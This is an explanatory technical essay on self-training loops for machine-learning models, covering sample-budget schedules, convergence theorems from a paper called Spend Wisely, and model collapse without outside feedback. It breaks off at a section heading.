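# Can a learner that trains on its own samples reach any target level if given enough of them?

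## The self-training loop and what "any target" means

A self-training loop improves a machine-learning model with data that the model itself produces. The model generates answers to a set of problems, a test picks out the good ones, and training makes the model give answers like those more often. The loop then repeats with the updated model. Developers of language models use such loops because expert-written examples are scarce and expensive, while a loop needs only problems and some way of marking the answers. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as repeated learning without continuous human supervision. They add that an automated loop still counts as self-improvement if it relies on outside components such as a proof checker, a stronger teacher model, or a reward model (a second model that scores outputs).

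### One round

Suppose a language model writes one answer to each of 1,000 arithmetic questions, and a short program accepts the 300 answers that match the correct results. The developer discards the other 700, trains the model on the accepted answers, and moves on to the next 1,000 questions. If 380 answers pass this time, the model's accuracy has risen by eight percentage points. The model wrote all 300 training answers itself, so the gain comes from selecting them using the checker's information about which answers were right.

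The usual notation is short. In round t the model generates N_t samples and the developer retains n_t of them, so here N_t is 1,000 and n_t is 300. T is the number of rounds. The checker gives each output x a score R(x) between 0 and 1, and the expected score r is the average of R(x) over everything the model might produce. With right-or-wrong marking, r is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in one attempt, about 0.30 in the example. The highest expected score that any setting of the model's parameters can reach is the attainable optimum, r*. (Strictly, r* may be a value that the score can only approach.)

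*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation slightly differently. The developer sets n_t in advance and generates samples until that many have passed, so N_t depends on the current model's pass rate. Retaining 300 samples takes about 1,000 attempts at a pass rate of 30% and about 500 at 60%. "More samples" can therefore mean more generated or more retained, and a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

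### Coverage and pass@k

Two models can have the same expected score of 0.30 on 1,000 questions but give the loop different amounts to learn from. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each question, repeated attempts will nearly always produce a correct answer, so the loop can learn from every question. If a model always solves the same 300 questions and never solves the other 700, the loop learns nothing from those 700, however many attempts it makes.

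Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct, separates the two models. For a single question with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. At k = 10, the model with a 30% chance on every problem scores about 97%, while the model with 300 certain successes still scores 30%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) points out that putting the observed success rate into this formula underestimates pass@k on average. The standard remedy is to generate n samples, count the c correct ones, and subtract from 1 the chance that k samples drawn without replacement are all wrong. This gives 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

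*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) defines "coverage" as the share of problems that at least one sample solves. In its experiments, Gemma-2B, a small language model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for how much probability a model gives to good answers. This sense is more useful for a self-training loop, because that probability governs how often sampling finds anything worth keeping. The paper's exact version measures the share of answers from a reference source that the model is at least N times less likely to give than the source is. It proves that keeping this share small is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, the method of drawing N answers and returning the best one, to work well.

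### Where the loop comes from

The loop is older than its use on language models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced a version called expert iteration for the board game Hex. It combined a fast neural network (the "apprentice"), which proposes a move without looking ahead, with a slower tree search (the "expert"), which plays out thousands of continuations before choosing a move. In each round, the network played against itself, the search found strong moves for positions from those games, and a new network trained on those moves. The search then used the new network to choose which continuations to explore.

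Two of their results show why performance improves from round to round. A network trained to imitate a plain search was about as strong as that search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. When the network guided the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. The expert's strength limits what the apprentice can learn within one round, but each round builds a better expert, which raises the limit.

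Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) ran a closely related procedure on a much larger scale in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Their program, AlphaZero, started from random play and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish. AlphaZero learned from lost games as well as won ones, whereas the arithmetic example discards its failures. The only outside judgement came from the rules of the game, which settle every finished game as a win, a draw or a loss, and few tasks have a checker that is so exact and takes so little compute.

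For language models, the usual reference point is *STaR*, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, to write out its reasoning before each answer, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated. They found that this loop eventually stalls because problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data. So they showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had failed and had it write reasoning that leads there, which supplies outside information where the loop has none. GPT-J at first solved under 1% of two-digit sums. After 16 rounds of 10,000 problems each, its overall accuracy on sums of one to five digits was 89.5%.

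### Three meanings of "no ceiling"

The weakest claim is that for any target expected score below r*, some sample budget is enough for the loop to reach it. A higher target may need a bigger budget, and the developer may have to know the target before choosing the budget.

A stronger claim is that one rule for growing the budget, such as doubling the number of retained samples each round, is enough for the loop to eventually pass every score below r*. A developer who follows that rule would never have to name a target.

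The most ambitious claim drops r* altogether: capability grows without any bound.

The target-by-target claim is that for every target there is a budget that reaches it, so the budget can depend on the target. This does not imply that one fixed budget reaches every target, just as every whole number has a larger one but no whole number is larger than all the others. *Spend Wisely*, by Yang and colleagues, shows this difference inside a self-training loop by solving a toy case exactly.

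In the toy case, the model's outputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve. Training can move the curve's centre but can't change its width. The checker is more likely to accept numbers near zero. With the simplest settings, the curve has a standard deviation of 1 and the checker accepts an output x with probability exp(−x²/2). After each round, the centre moves to the average of the accepted samples. On average this halves its distance from zero, so the starting point soon has little effect. But each round adds new noise, because the average is taken over finitely many samples.

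Suppose the developer retains the same number of samples, n, in every round. The halving shrinks the old noise while each round adds new noise, so the variance settles at 2/(3n) however many rounds follow. The attainable optimum r* in this setting is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. With n = 10, the average score settles at about 0.696. Reaching 0.70 takes 17 retained samples per round, and reaching 0.707 takes about 1,100. Any target below r* can therefore be reached with a large enough n, but no single n is large enough for all of them.

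If the developer instead starts with 10 retained samples and doubles the number every round, the noise variance falls by roughly half each time. This single schedule eventually passes 0.70, 0.707 and any other target below r*. How the samples are divided among rounds matters as well as their total number. With 10,000 retained samples, the loop ends at 0.696 if it uses ten per round, but gets just past 0.707 if it uses 1,250 per round for eight rounds, with the centre starting at 1. The general convergence theorems in *Spend Wisely* have the same logical form, but their assumptions need to be examined separately.

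An expected score cannot exceed 1, so none of this shows whether capability can grow without bound. That claim needs another measure, such as performance on problems that keep getting harder. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, similarly distinguish "bounded self-refinement", which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey study the bounded kind. Performance may have a ceiling even on a rating scale with no upper limit. Silver and colleagues mention the common belief that perfect chess ends in a draw. If that is right, no amount of training will let a program beat a perfect opponent.

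### What can impose a ceiling

The most obvious source of a ceiling is the scoring scale. A model that answers all 1,000 questions on an arithmetic test correctly scores 1, and any further improvement would show up only on a harder test.

The model class, meaning the range of behaviour the parameters can produce, may limit the loop to a level well below the top of the scale. In the toy case the scale goes up to 1 but r* is 0.7071, because a bell curve of fixed width always puts some outputs away from zero. More samples cannot raise r*, though a more flexible model could. Nobody knows r* for a large language model on a realistic range of tasks, so a guarantee of reaching "any target below r*" may be strong or weak.

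The loop raises the checker's score, which may not measure the quality the developer wanted. Zelikman and colleagues met this problem on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. A random guess is right about one time in five, so a filter that checks only the final answer lets through a lot of bad reasoning. If the checker can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, extra samples add more of both.

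Finally, the loop can retain only what the current model generates, which at first is the starting model's output. When Zelikman and colleagues tried GPT-2, an earlier and weaker model, the loop failed to get started even on arithmetic. If the starting model gives a correct answer zero probability, and training on other problems never raises that probability, no number of samples will produce that answer.

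Even a learner with no mathematical ceiling is limited in practice by how many samples it can draw. Brown and colleagues observe that, with unlimited samples, a model that gives every sequence of text some non-zero probability will eventually solve every problem, but sampling is practical only if a feasible number of samples is enough. An answer with a probability of one in a million has an even chance of turning up within about 700,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of one in 10^30 would need about 7 × 10^29 attempts for the same chance, far more than anyone could ever make.

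It is hard to tell from experiments whether a model has zero probability of producing a correct answer or only a very small one. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from eight Pythia models and did not solve a single CodeContests problem. Probabilities of exactly zero would produce that result, and so would probabilities of one in a billion. Language models normally give every string some probability, however small, unless the sampling method cuts off the unlikely options. Much of what looks like a ceiling set by the starting model is therefore, strictly speaking, a need for more samples, although a target that needs 10^30 samples is still out of reach in practice.

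The literature contains three main positions on how far the loop can go:

- A loop that retains a growing number of samples from round to round can come as close as one likes to the attainable optimum, which is the position that *Spend Wisely* supports.
- A loop that receives no outside information cannot keep improving and tends towards model collapse, a loss of accuracy or variety that sets in when models train repeatedly on unselected output of earlier models.
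- The starting model limits the gains, because selection and training mostly make more frequent what that model could already produce.

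## The case that growing sample budgets reach any attainable target

A good checker moves the model towards better outputs in every round, but never exactly, because each round trains on a limited number of samples and a small batch can be unrepresentative by chance. The case for growing budgets is that this sampling noise is the main limit on improvement, and that enough samples remove it.

### Boosting as a precedent

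Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved a theorem of the same form for programs that learn from labelled examples to sort items into two classes. A weak learner does only slightly better than a coin toss, however the examples are distributed. A strong learner reaches, with high probability, any error rate above zero that its user chooses. Schapire showed that every task with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong one.

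His construction, now called boosting, trains the weak learner three times. The learner gets its first rule from ordinary examples. It gets the second from a mixture on which the first rule is right only half the time, so the second rule must capture something the first missed. The third comes only from examples on which the first two disagree, and the final prediction is the majority vote of the three rules. If each rule has an error rate of at most q on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3q² − 2q³. When q is 40%, one vote lowers the bound to 35.2%. Using these votes as the rules in larger votes lowers it below 0.3% after six levels, which can take up to 729 weak rules.

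In this construction, an outside source labels every example with the correct answer, including the examples that the current rule gets wrong. A self-training loop usually discards its wrong answers without learning the correct ones.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) adapts boosting to the loop by adding an outside source of answers. In each round, the model makes k attempts at every prompt in a fixed set, and an exact checker picks out the correct answers. The prompts that the model failed go to an outside labeller, such as a person, who must answer at least a fraction β of them correctly. Amin and colleagues prove that accuracy can then get arbitrarily close to 100%. For a labeller who is right a tenth of the time, a set of 1,000 prompts and a target of 99%, their formula gives 74 rounds with 156 attempts per prompt.

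This result depends on the labeller, which in each round solves at least a tenth of whatever the model still fails. Amin and colleagues also measure accuracy on the prompts the model trains on and assume that training reproduces the data exactly, so the theorem doesn't extend to new prompts.

### Selection with unlimited samples

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop with selection and no outside labels. Its example is an image generator that offers several pictures for each request. The user picks one, the chosen pictures spread on the web, and the next generator trains on them. In the mathematical version, the user picks picture x from K pictures with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) measures how much people like it.

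Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in every round. The rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest value of e^r the starting model can reach. The model therefore keeps improving as long as some of its outputs are better than others. In the limit, all its outputs are at the highest level the starting model could already reach.

The proof assumes infinitely many samples in each round, so a developer can't use it to decide how many to draw. It also assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution and that people's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which preferences shift along with the model, which changes where the loop settles.

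This kind of convergence reduces variety. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues had a generator produce 50,000 small images per round and kept 2,500 of them, favouring those that resembled aeroplanes. Over ten rounds, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. In another experiment, they favoured images that a classifier labelled confidently, whatever the class, and some of the ten classes still displaced others. Mixing real photographs back in kept the classes roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

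The real photographs that prevent collapse can also limit the improvement. Suppose the user chooses between two pictures, and a third of the training data is chosen pictures while the rest comes from a fixed reference set. Under the paper's update rule, no picture can then become more than twice as likely as it was in the reference set, however many rounds follow.

### The Gaussian model, step by step

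In *Spend Wisely* (a NeurIPS 2025 spotlight paper), Yang and colleagues replaced the infinite samples with finite ones. In the general form of their Gaussian (bell-curve) example, the curve has centre θ and fixed variance σ². The checker accepts an output x with probability exp(−x²/(2κ²)), so a smaller κ makes it stricter.

The accepted outputs have a density proportional to the product of two bell curves:

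exp(−x²/(2κ²)) × exp(−(x − θ)²/(2σ²))

Such a product is itself a bell curve. Collecting the terms in x² and x gives it a centre of θ/a and a variance of σ²/a, where a = 1 + σ²/κ². Training then moves the model's centre to the average of the n_t accepted outputs, and an average of n_t values has 1/n_t of the variance of a single value. So one round does this:

new θ = θ/a + noise, where the noise has variance σ²/(a·n_t)

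Selection divides the old error by a, and the finite sample adds new noise. (Without selection a would be 1, so nothing would shrink and the noise would pile up.) Each later round divides the noise by a again, and so divides its variance by a². With the rounds numbered from 0 to T − 1, the centre ends with this variance:

V = sum over t of σ² / (n_t · a^(2(T−t)−1))

Noise from early rounds shrinks over later rounds, but noise from the last round does not, so samples are more useful late than early. The weight on 1/n_t in the sum grows by a factor of a² per round, and for a fixed total number of samples the sum is smallest when n_t grows by the square root of that factor. The best schedule therefore multiplies the retained samples by a in every round, which is the paper's first theorem. If κ equals σ, the best schedule doubles the retained samples each round. If κ is twice σ, selection is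 gentler and the best growth is 25% a round.

This example uses σ = κ = 1, a starting centre of 1, and 1,023 retained samples in total. The figures below come from putting these values into the formulas in *Spend Wisely* and do not appear in the paper.

| Schedule | Variance of the final centre | Expected score | Shortfall from r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal rounds (about 102 samples each) | 0.0065 | 0.7060 | 0.0011 |
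| Ten doubling rounds (1, 2, 4, up to 512) | 0.0020 | 0.7068 | 0.0003 |
| Six equal rounds (about 170 samples each) | 0.0039 | 0.7064 | 0.0007 |

Over ten rounds, doubling the number of samples each round leaves less than a third of the variance that equal rounds leave. But ten is too many for equal rounds, because the starting error has almost gone after six and the extra rounds only spread the samples more thinly. Compared with six equal rounds, doubling cuts the shortfall by about half. All three schedules end within 0.2% of r*.

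### Why r* is 0.707

With the centre at exactly zero, the expected score is 1/√a, which is 0.707 when σ = κ = 1. The fixed width of the curve sets this limit, and a stricter checker lowers it. At κ = 1/3, the same family of models has an r* of 0.316.

Suppose training could also narrow the curve. With unlimited samples and a centre already at zero, the variance would fall to 1/2 after one round, 1/3 after two and 1/11 after ten. The expected score would be 0.957 after the tenth round and would keep approaching 1 with further rounds.

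Ferbach and colleagues study this setting. When the user chooses among very many candidates, their selection rule reweights the outputs exactly as this checker does, and they prove that the score converges to the maximum of 1. With the same starting model and checker, the other loop converges to only 0.707 because it can't narrow its curve. How high an "attainable target" can be therefore depends on the model class.

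### The general theorems

Yang and colleagues then turn to a much wider class of models. In each round, the developer takes one gradient step, a small change to the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average loss on the retained samples. The loss is low when the model gives those samples high probability.

Theorem 4.1 concerns a developer who keeps the same number of samples, n_0, in every round. There is a constant c > 0 such that, for any number of rounds, the expected score ends at least c/√n_0 below r* with probability at least 1/4.

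Any schedule that increases from round to round brings the expected score within ε of r* after enough rounds, for every ε above zero (Theorem 4.2). The same schedule can therefore reach every target below r*.

The guarantee in Theorem 4.2 holds with probability at least 1 minus the sum of 1/n_t⁴ over all rounds. If the schedule starts at ten samples and doubles, this lower bound is about 99.99%. The theorem gives no guarantee if the schedule starts at one sample, because the first term of the sum is already 1.

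Theorem 4.3 covers exponential growth, in which each round retains a fixed multiple of the previous round's samples. For a suitable multiple, the shortfall after T rounds is at most proportional to (1 + ζ)^(−2T), where ζ is a positive constant that depends on the problem. The proof in the appendix supports only (1 + ζ)^(−T), which is still exponential but means the loop may need twice as many rounds as the stated rate implies. The multiple used in the proof also depends on constants that a developer wouldn't normally know.

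Theorem 4.4 compares how much computation each schedule needs, for generation and training together, to come within ε of r*. On the hardest problem that satisfies the assumptions, the exponential schedule needs an amount that grows no faster than 1/ε², while a linear schedule needs at least on the order of 1/ε⁴. A constant schedule never gets that close if ε is small enough. Because the comparison is between worst cases, a linear schedule could still need less computation on a particular task.

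Yang and colleagues argue that random errors in the checker's scores do not change these results, provided the errors average to zero. They leave biased checkers to future work, and a biased checker could move the model just as steadily toward the wrong result.

### What the assumptions rule out

The theorems rest on three assumptions, B.1 to B.3, and on a condition about the starting model.

Assumption B.1 limits the size of the set of possible parameter values and how abruptly the loss can change. It also requires the squared slope of the loss to be at least a fixed multiple of the loss, so wherever the loss is above zero, there is a slope to follow downhill.

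Under Assumption B.2, progress carries over between rounds. The model trains on samples from its old version, but after the update it generates different ones. If the update improves the fit to the old version's retained samples, B.2 guarantees at least a fixed fraction of that improvement on the new version's retained samples.

Assumption B.3 requires the score's shortfall from r* to lie between two fixed multiples of the loss, so a model with zero loss also has the best attainable score.

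B.1 and B.3 together rule out poor local optima. B.1 prevents the loop from getting stuck while the loss is above zero, and B.3 prevents it from reaching zero loss with a score below the best attainable. Real loops can easily reach zero loss with a low score. The earlier model that always solves only the same 300 of 1,000 questions already gives its retained answers with certainty, so its loss is zero and training changes nothing. Under B.3, 0.30 would then have to be the best attainable score. If other parameter values answer more questions, B.3 is false and the theorems do not apply.

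Yang and colleagues also assume that the starting model is "sufficiently accurate" and already produces outputs at every score level between 0 and 1 with at least some minimum frequency. For a right-or-wrong checker, the natural equivalent is a success rate above zero. The theorems therefore assume a fair amount of coverage before the first round. They show that sampling noise need not stop the loop, provided nothing else does.

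### A mismatch between the theorem and the example

Yang and colleagues describe the Gaussian model as a special case that satisfies all their assumptions, but its exact solution doesn't fit Theorem 4.1. With σ = κ = 1 and n samples in every round, the average shortfall settles at about 0.118/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples per round cuts this shortfall by a factor of 100, but cuts the theorem's lower bound, c/√n_0, by only a factor of 10. For any value of c, the shortfall therefore drops below the bound once n_0 is large enough.

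The explanation is that the lower half of B.3 fails in the Gaussian model. The expected loss there is 1/4 + θ²/8, leaving out a constant that would only make it larger. At θ = 0 the score is the best attainable, so the shortfall is zero, but the loss is still 1/4. The lower half of B.3 requires some positive multiple of the loss to be no greater than the shortfall, which is impossible in this case. The appendix gives a value for the upper multiple in the Gaussian case but none for the lower one.

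The square root comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that an average over n_0 samples typically differs from its true value by an amount proportional to 1/√n_0. The proof applies this to the loss, then uses B.3 to convert the result into a shortfall in score. In the Gaussian model, the centre also differs from zero by an amount proportional to 1/√n_0. But the score is flat at its peak, so the shortfall is proportional to the square of that error, which is proportional to 1/n_0.

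The proofs for growing budgets have a related weakness. B.1 states the slope condition for one sample at a time, but the proofs apply it to the average over all the retained samples. Suppose a round retains two outputs, −1 and 1, and the model's centre is at 0. The loss on each output has a nonzero slope, but the two slopes cancel, so the average loss stays at 1/2. The proofs work only if a single setting of the parameters fits all the retained samples perfectly.

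Language models rarely meet that condition. A problem usually has many correct written solutions, and a model can't give each a probability near 1. Its loss therefore stays above zero even if every answer it writes is correct. Taken literally, the proofs cover only models that end up with a single answer to each question.

The exact result for the Gaussian model still holds, but it gives a fixed budget a milder penalty than Theorem 4.1 does. In the Gaussian model, halving the shortfall takes twice as many samples per round, whereas it would take four times as many if the shortfall were proportional to 1/√n_0. For language models, the theorems are better read as a reason to expect growing budgets to help than as a guarantee of reaching r*.

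### Does the budget have to grow?

A constant schedule fails in Theorem 4.4 because the developer chooses n_0 before ε. A developer who knows the target can choose a large enough n_0, so the important difference is then how many more samples the constant schedule needs.

In the Gaussian model with a starting centre of 1, equal rounds reach an average score of 0.707 with the fewest retained samples, about 8,600 in total, when there are seven rounds. Doubling rounds need about 3,300. For a target ten times closer to r*, equal rounds need about 106,000 and doubling rounds about 33,000, so the advantage of doubling rises only from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 3.2.

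The equal schedule wastes samples because it draws enough for full precision in every round, including the early ones, when the model is still far from the optimum. This waste is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so the advantage also grows slowly. The inequalities behind the general theorems show the same logarithmic gap. A constant schedule chosen to suit the target needs on the order of 1/ε² times the logarithm of 1/ε samples, compared with 1/ε² for the exponential schedule.

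Growing the sample budget matters most when the developer can't fix the target in advance, which is normally the case with a language model because nobody knows its r*. But the rounds soon become large, since ten doublings multiply the size of a round by 1,024.

### The experiments

Yang and colleagues tested the schedules on Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, using arithmetic word problems generated from templates. GSM-Symbolic is about as hard as ordinary grade-school problems, P1 adds one clause to each question, and P2 adds two. As in STaR, they checked only the final answer. The constant schedules retained 2,560, 7,680 or 25,600 samples per round, and the exponential one started at 2,560 and doubled each round. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out questions. For the constant and linear types, it shows only the best schedule.

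| Schedule | GSM-Symbolic | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Constant (25,600 per round) | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Linear (7,680 more each round) | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Doubling from 2,560 | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

Doubling beat the best constant schedule on all three sets, by 5.6 percentage points on P1 and by less than two points on the others. On GSM-Symbolic, the constant schedule gained 8.4 points and doubling gained 10.1. A mixed schedule, which grew linearly until progress stopped and then exponentially, did slightly better than pure doubling on GSM-Symbolic (66.0%) but worse on P1 and P2.

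The runs used only roughly equal compute. Each had about 1,000 training updates and took about 400 GPU-hours, but the compute needed for generation depends on how many attempts fail the check. When Yang and colleagues plotted accuracy against total computation, the linear schedules fell behind doubling once the budget was large. With 256 samples per update, 1,000 updates allow ten rounds of the largest constant schedule and only six or seven rounds of doubling, which is few for testing theorems about what happens after many rounds. Yang and colleagues report one accuracy per schedule and set, without error margins, and describe abrupt changes in accuracy under some of the larger exponential schedules. The small leads on GSM-Symbolic and P2 could therefore be partly luck.

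The second experiment had an image model remove noise from pictures of handwritten digits. The checker compared each cleaned picture with the original, which few real tasks would allow. The measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better. At the lower noise level, the model went from 40.92 to 44.84 with exponential growth, compared with 44.64 for the best linear schedule and 44.18 for the best constant one. At the higher noise level, the linear schedule did best, reaching 40.26, compared with 40.14 for exponential growth and 39.91 for the constant schedule. Yang and colleagues chose the exponential settings after a small search but tried three preset sizes each for the constant and linear schedules, so the comparison gives exponential growth a slight advantage.

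Both experiments support the practical advice to retain more samples in later rounds. They can't show that the loop reaches the attainable optimum, because nobody knows r* for either model. In the image experiment, the constant schedules levelled off and then got worse. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model adapts to quirks of its training samples. The theory doesn't account for overfitting, since it allows only one gradient step per round on fresh samples. Some of the growing schedules also declined under very long training. Under Theorem 4.2, a growing schedule that has come close to r* should stay there, so either those runs had not yet come close or the assumptions fail for these models.

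## The case that a loop without outside information cannot improve

The convergence results for growing budgets all depend on a checker. Without one, the loop trains on everything it generates. The second of the three positions holds that such a loop cannot improve, however many samples it draws. The main argument for this position comes from information theory.

### What processing cannot add

Suppose a language model is asked what year a bridge opened, and 1931 and 1932 are equally likely before any evidence. Its training data contained one report, from a newspaper that gets such dates right 80% of the time. The trained model gives the newspaper's year in 80% of its answers and the other year in 20%. A million answers would make it almost certain which year the newspaper printed, but would add no evidence about when the bridge opened beyond that one report.

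The data processing inequality makes this general. Let M be an unknown fact about the world, D everything the model learned from, and Y anything that a procedure computes from D, with or without random numbers unrelated to M. Then

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. In the example, it takes 1 bit to settle the opening year, and the newspaper report carries 0.28 bits. A single answer from the model carries 0.10 bits, and a very large number of answers carries almost 0.28. Drawing more samples brings the total closer to what the model started with but never above it.

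*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares training on one's own samples with bootstrapping, a statistical method that resamples one data set many times to estimate how uncertain a result is. Bootstrapping can't create information that the original data set lacked.

The inequality limits the model's information, but its expected score can still rise. Over many questions like the one about the bridge, the model answers correctly 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A developer could draw 1,000 answers to each question, keep those that give the more common year, and train on them. The new model would always repeat the newspaper's year, so it would be right 80% of the time, a gain of 12 points without any outside information. The inequality therefore limits this loop to 80%, but it does not prove that the loop cannot improve.

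### Exact imitation has no direction

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, gives a separate argument about loops that only imitate. Suppose a successor model R trains on unlimited samples from the current model Q. Standard training minimises the average of −log R(x) over those samples, and this average splits into two parts:

average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q), the entropy of the current model, does not depend on the successor. D(Q‖R), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the successor departs from the current model. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two are identical, so the best successor is an exact copy.

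In the bridge example, a successor that copies the 80/20 split has an average loss of 0.72 bits per answer. One that moves to 90/10 would be right more often (74% instead of 68%), but its loss would be 0.79 bits, so training pushes it back to 80/20. If a successor does improve, something besides imitation must have caused it, such as the filter that kept only the more common year. Zenil counts any such cause as part of the loop.

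With finitely many samples, the copy is imperfect and variety shrinks. Zenil measures variety by the chance that two randomly drawn answers differ. If the successor reproduces the frequencies in its training batch, each round reduces that chance by an average fraction of 1/N_t. N_t equals n_t here because the loop discards nothing. The model in the bridge example starts with a 32% chance that two answers differ. With 100 answers per round, that chance falls on average to about 12% after 100 rounds and 0.2% after 500.

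An earlier version of Zenil's paper claimed that collapse is inevitable once the share of outside data in training falls towards zero, but the current version drops this claim. Its results on copying and lost variety apply to closed loops, in which the model's own output is both the training material and the standard of success. Zenil excludes self-play, proof checkers and measured performance such as a program's running time. The formula for lost variety describes pure resampling, and Zenil does not present it as a law about neural networks.

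### Model collapse and how fast it happens

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) recounts the result that made the problem widely known. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fitted a bell curve to some data, drew a new data set of the same size from the fitted curve, fitted another curve to that, and repeated the process. The curve's centre wandered arbitrarily far from its true value, and its width shrank towards zero.

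Xu and colleagues repeated a version of this 10,000 times with 100 samples per round and a true variance of 1. The fitted variance was below 0.05 in about 10% of runs after 100 rounds, and in over 70% after 500 rounds. In a few runs the variance grew instead, and the largest exceeded 10,000. The average error therefore grew enormously while the typical model lost nearly all its variety. This is one reason researchers disagree about how to define collapse.

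*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple language model that learns how often each word follows a given context. If each model trains only on the previous one's output, the models always end up producing a single word after that context. With n samples per round, this takes between about n and n² rounds on average, and the paper's simulations suggest that it is closer to n.

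Seddik and colleagues also proved that each word's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. In the bridge example, the loop has an 80% chance of producing a model that always gives the newspaper's year and a 20% chance of producing one that always gives the other. Over many such questions, the final models are still right 68% of the time, so the drift removes all the variety without changing the average accuracy.

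Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that collapse is slow when samples are plentiful. According to their bound, a word that appears 1,000 times in the original data has at least a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rounds. For a word that appears ten times, the guaranteed chance is only about 10%, so rare material is at risk first. The width of a fitted bell curve takes roughly n rounds to vanish, where n is the number of samples drawn each round.

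At these rates, collapse is a minor concern for a short loop with large batches. By Zenil's formula, ten rounds of a million samples each would remove about 0.001% of the variety, but nothing in such a loop would make the learner better.

### The Gaussian model without selection

The Gaussian model from the case for growing budgets shows the difference between staying in place and improving. Without selection, the factor a, by which each round divides the old error, equals 1, so one round does this:

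new θ = θ + noise, where the noise has variance σ²/n_t

Nothing pulls the centre back, so the errors accumulate as a random walk. After T rounds, the variance of the centre is

V = σ² × (1/n_0 + 1/n_1 + … + 1/n_(T−1))

With 100 samples per round, the variance of the curve's centre reaches σ² after 100 rounds, so the centre has typically drifted by about the width of the curve. If the number of samples in round t instead grows as n_t = 100(t + 1)², the sum of the variances added in each round converges, and the total stays below 0.017σ² however many rounds are run.

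In the table, the centre starts at 1 and σ = κ = 1, as before, so the starting score is 0.551. The checker only scores the final model in the first two rows, but in the third it also selects the training samples. The figures come from the formulas above and the earlier selection formulas.

| Loop after 100 rounds | Retained samples | Variance of the centre | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection, 100 per round | 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.489 |
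| No selection, 100(t + 1)² in round t | 33.8 million | 0.016 | 0.550 |
| Selection, 100 per round | 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.706 |

Without selection, the loop with a growing budget uses nearly 34 million samples, and its score ends almost exactly where it started. Even an infinite budget would leave the score at 0.551. With selection, 10,000 retained samples bring the loop close to its attainable optimum of 0.707. Growing budgets remove noise in both cases, but only selection lets the score improve.

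Xu and colleagues study how likely a model trained on generated data is to end up, by chance, closer to the truth than the first model, which trained on real data. They prove that when the models estimate the centre of a bell curve, this probability never exceeds one half, however many samples each round uses. In one dimension, their formula gives about 6% after 100 rounds if every round is as large as the original data set, and about 32% if the size of round t grows as t². A developer without outside information could not tell which runs had improved.

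### How fast the budget must grow to stand still

The variance stays bounded only if the sum of 1/n_t converges, where n_t is the sample size in round t. Linear growth is slightly too slow. With n_t = 100(t + 1), the sum is a hundredth of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Xu and colleagues therefore require n_t to grow as t^(1+s) for some s above zero. They prove that this rate is enough for a wide class of models, provided the fitting method is unbiased and its error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. In simulations with 2,000 rounds, the errors levelled off when the sample size grew as t^1.1 but kept rising when it was the same in every round.

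The boundary between linear and faster growth matters little in practice. With linear growth from 100 samples, the variance is only 0.052σ² after 100 rounds and would take around 10^43 rounds to reach σ², far more than any real loop would run.

Bias is a more serious problem than random error. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but a biased fitting method shifts the model in the same direction every time. Suppose σ is 1 and every fit places the centre too high by 1/√n_t. With 100 samples per round, the bias alone moves the centre by 10 over 100 rounds, while the random errors typically move it by about 1. Increasing the sample size as t² is no longer enough to limit the drift, because the bias per round then shrinks only as 1/t, and the sum of these shifts grows without limit.

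Xu and colleagues show that, in general, if the bias shrinks as 1/n^ρ with ρ below 1, the budget must grow faster than t^(1/ρ) to prevent collapse. If the bias stays the same however many samples the developer draws, no schedule prevents it.

### Keeping old data or adding real data

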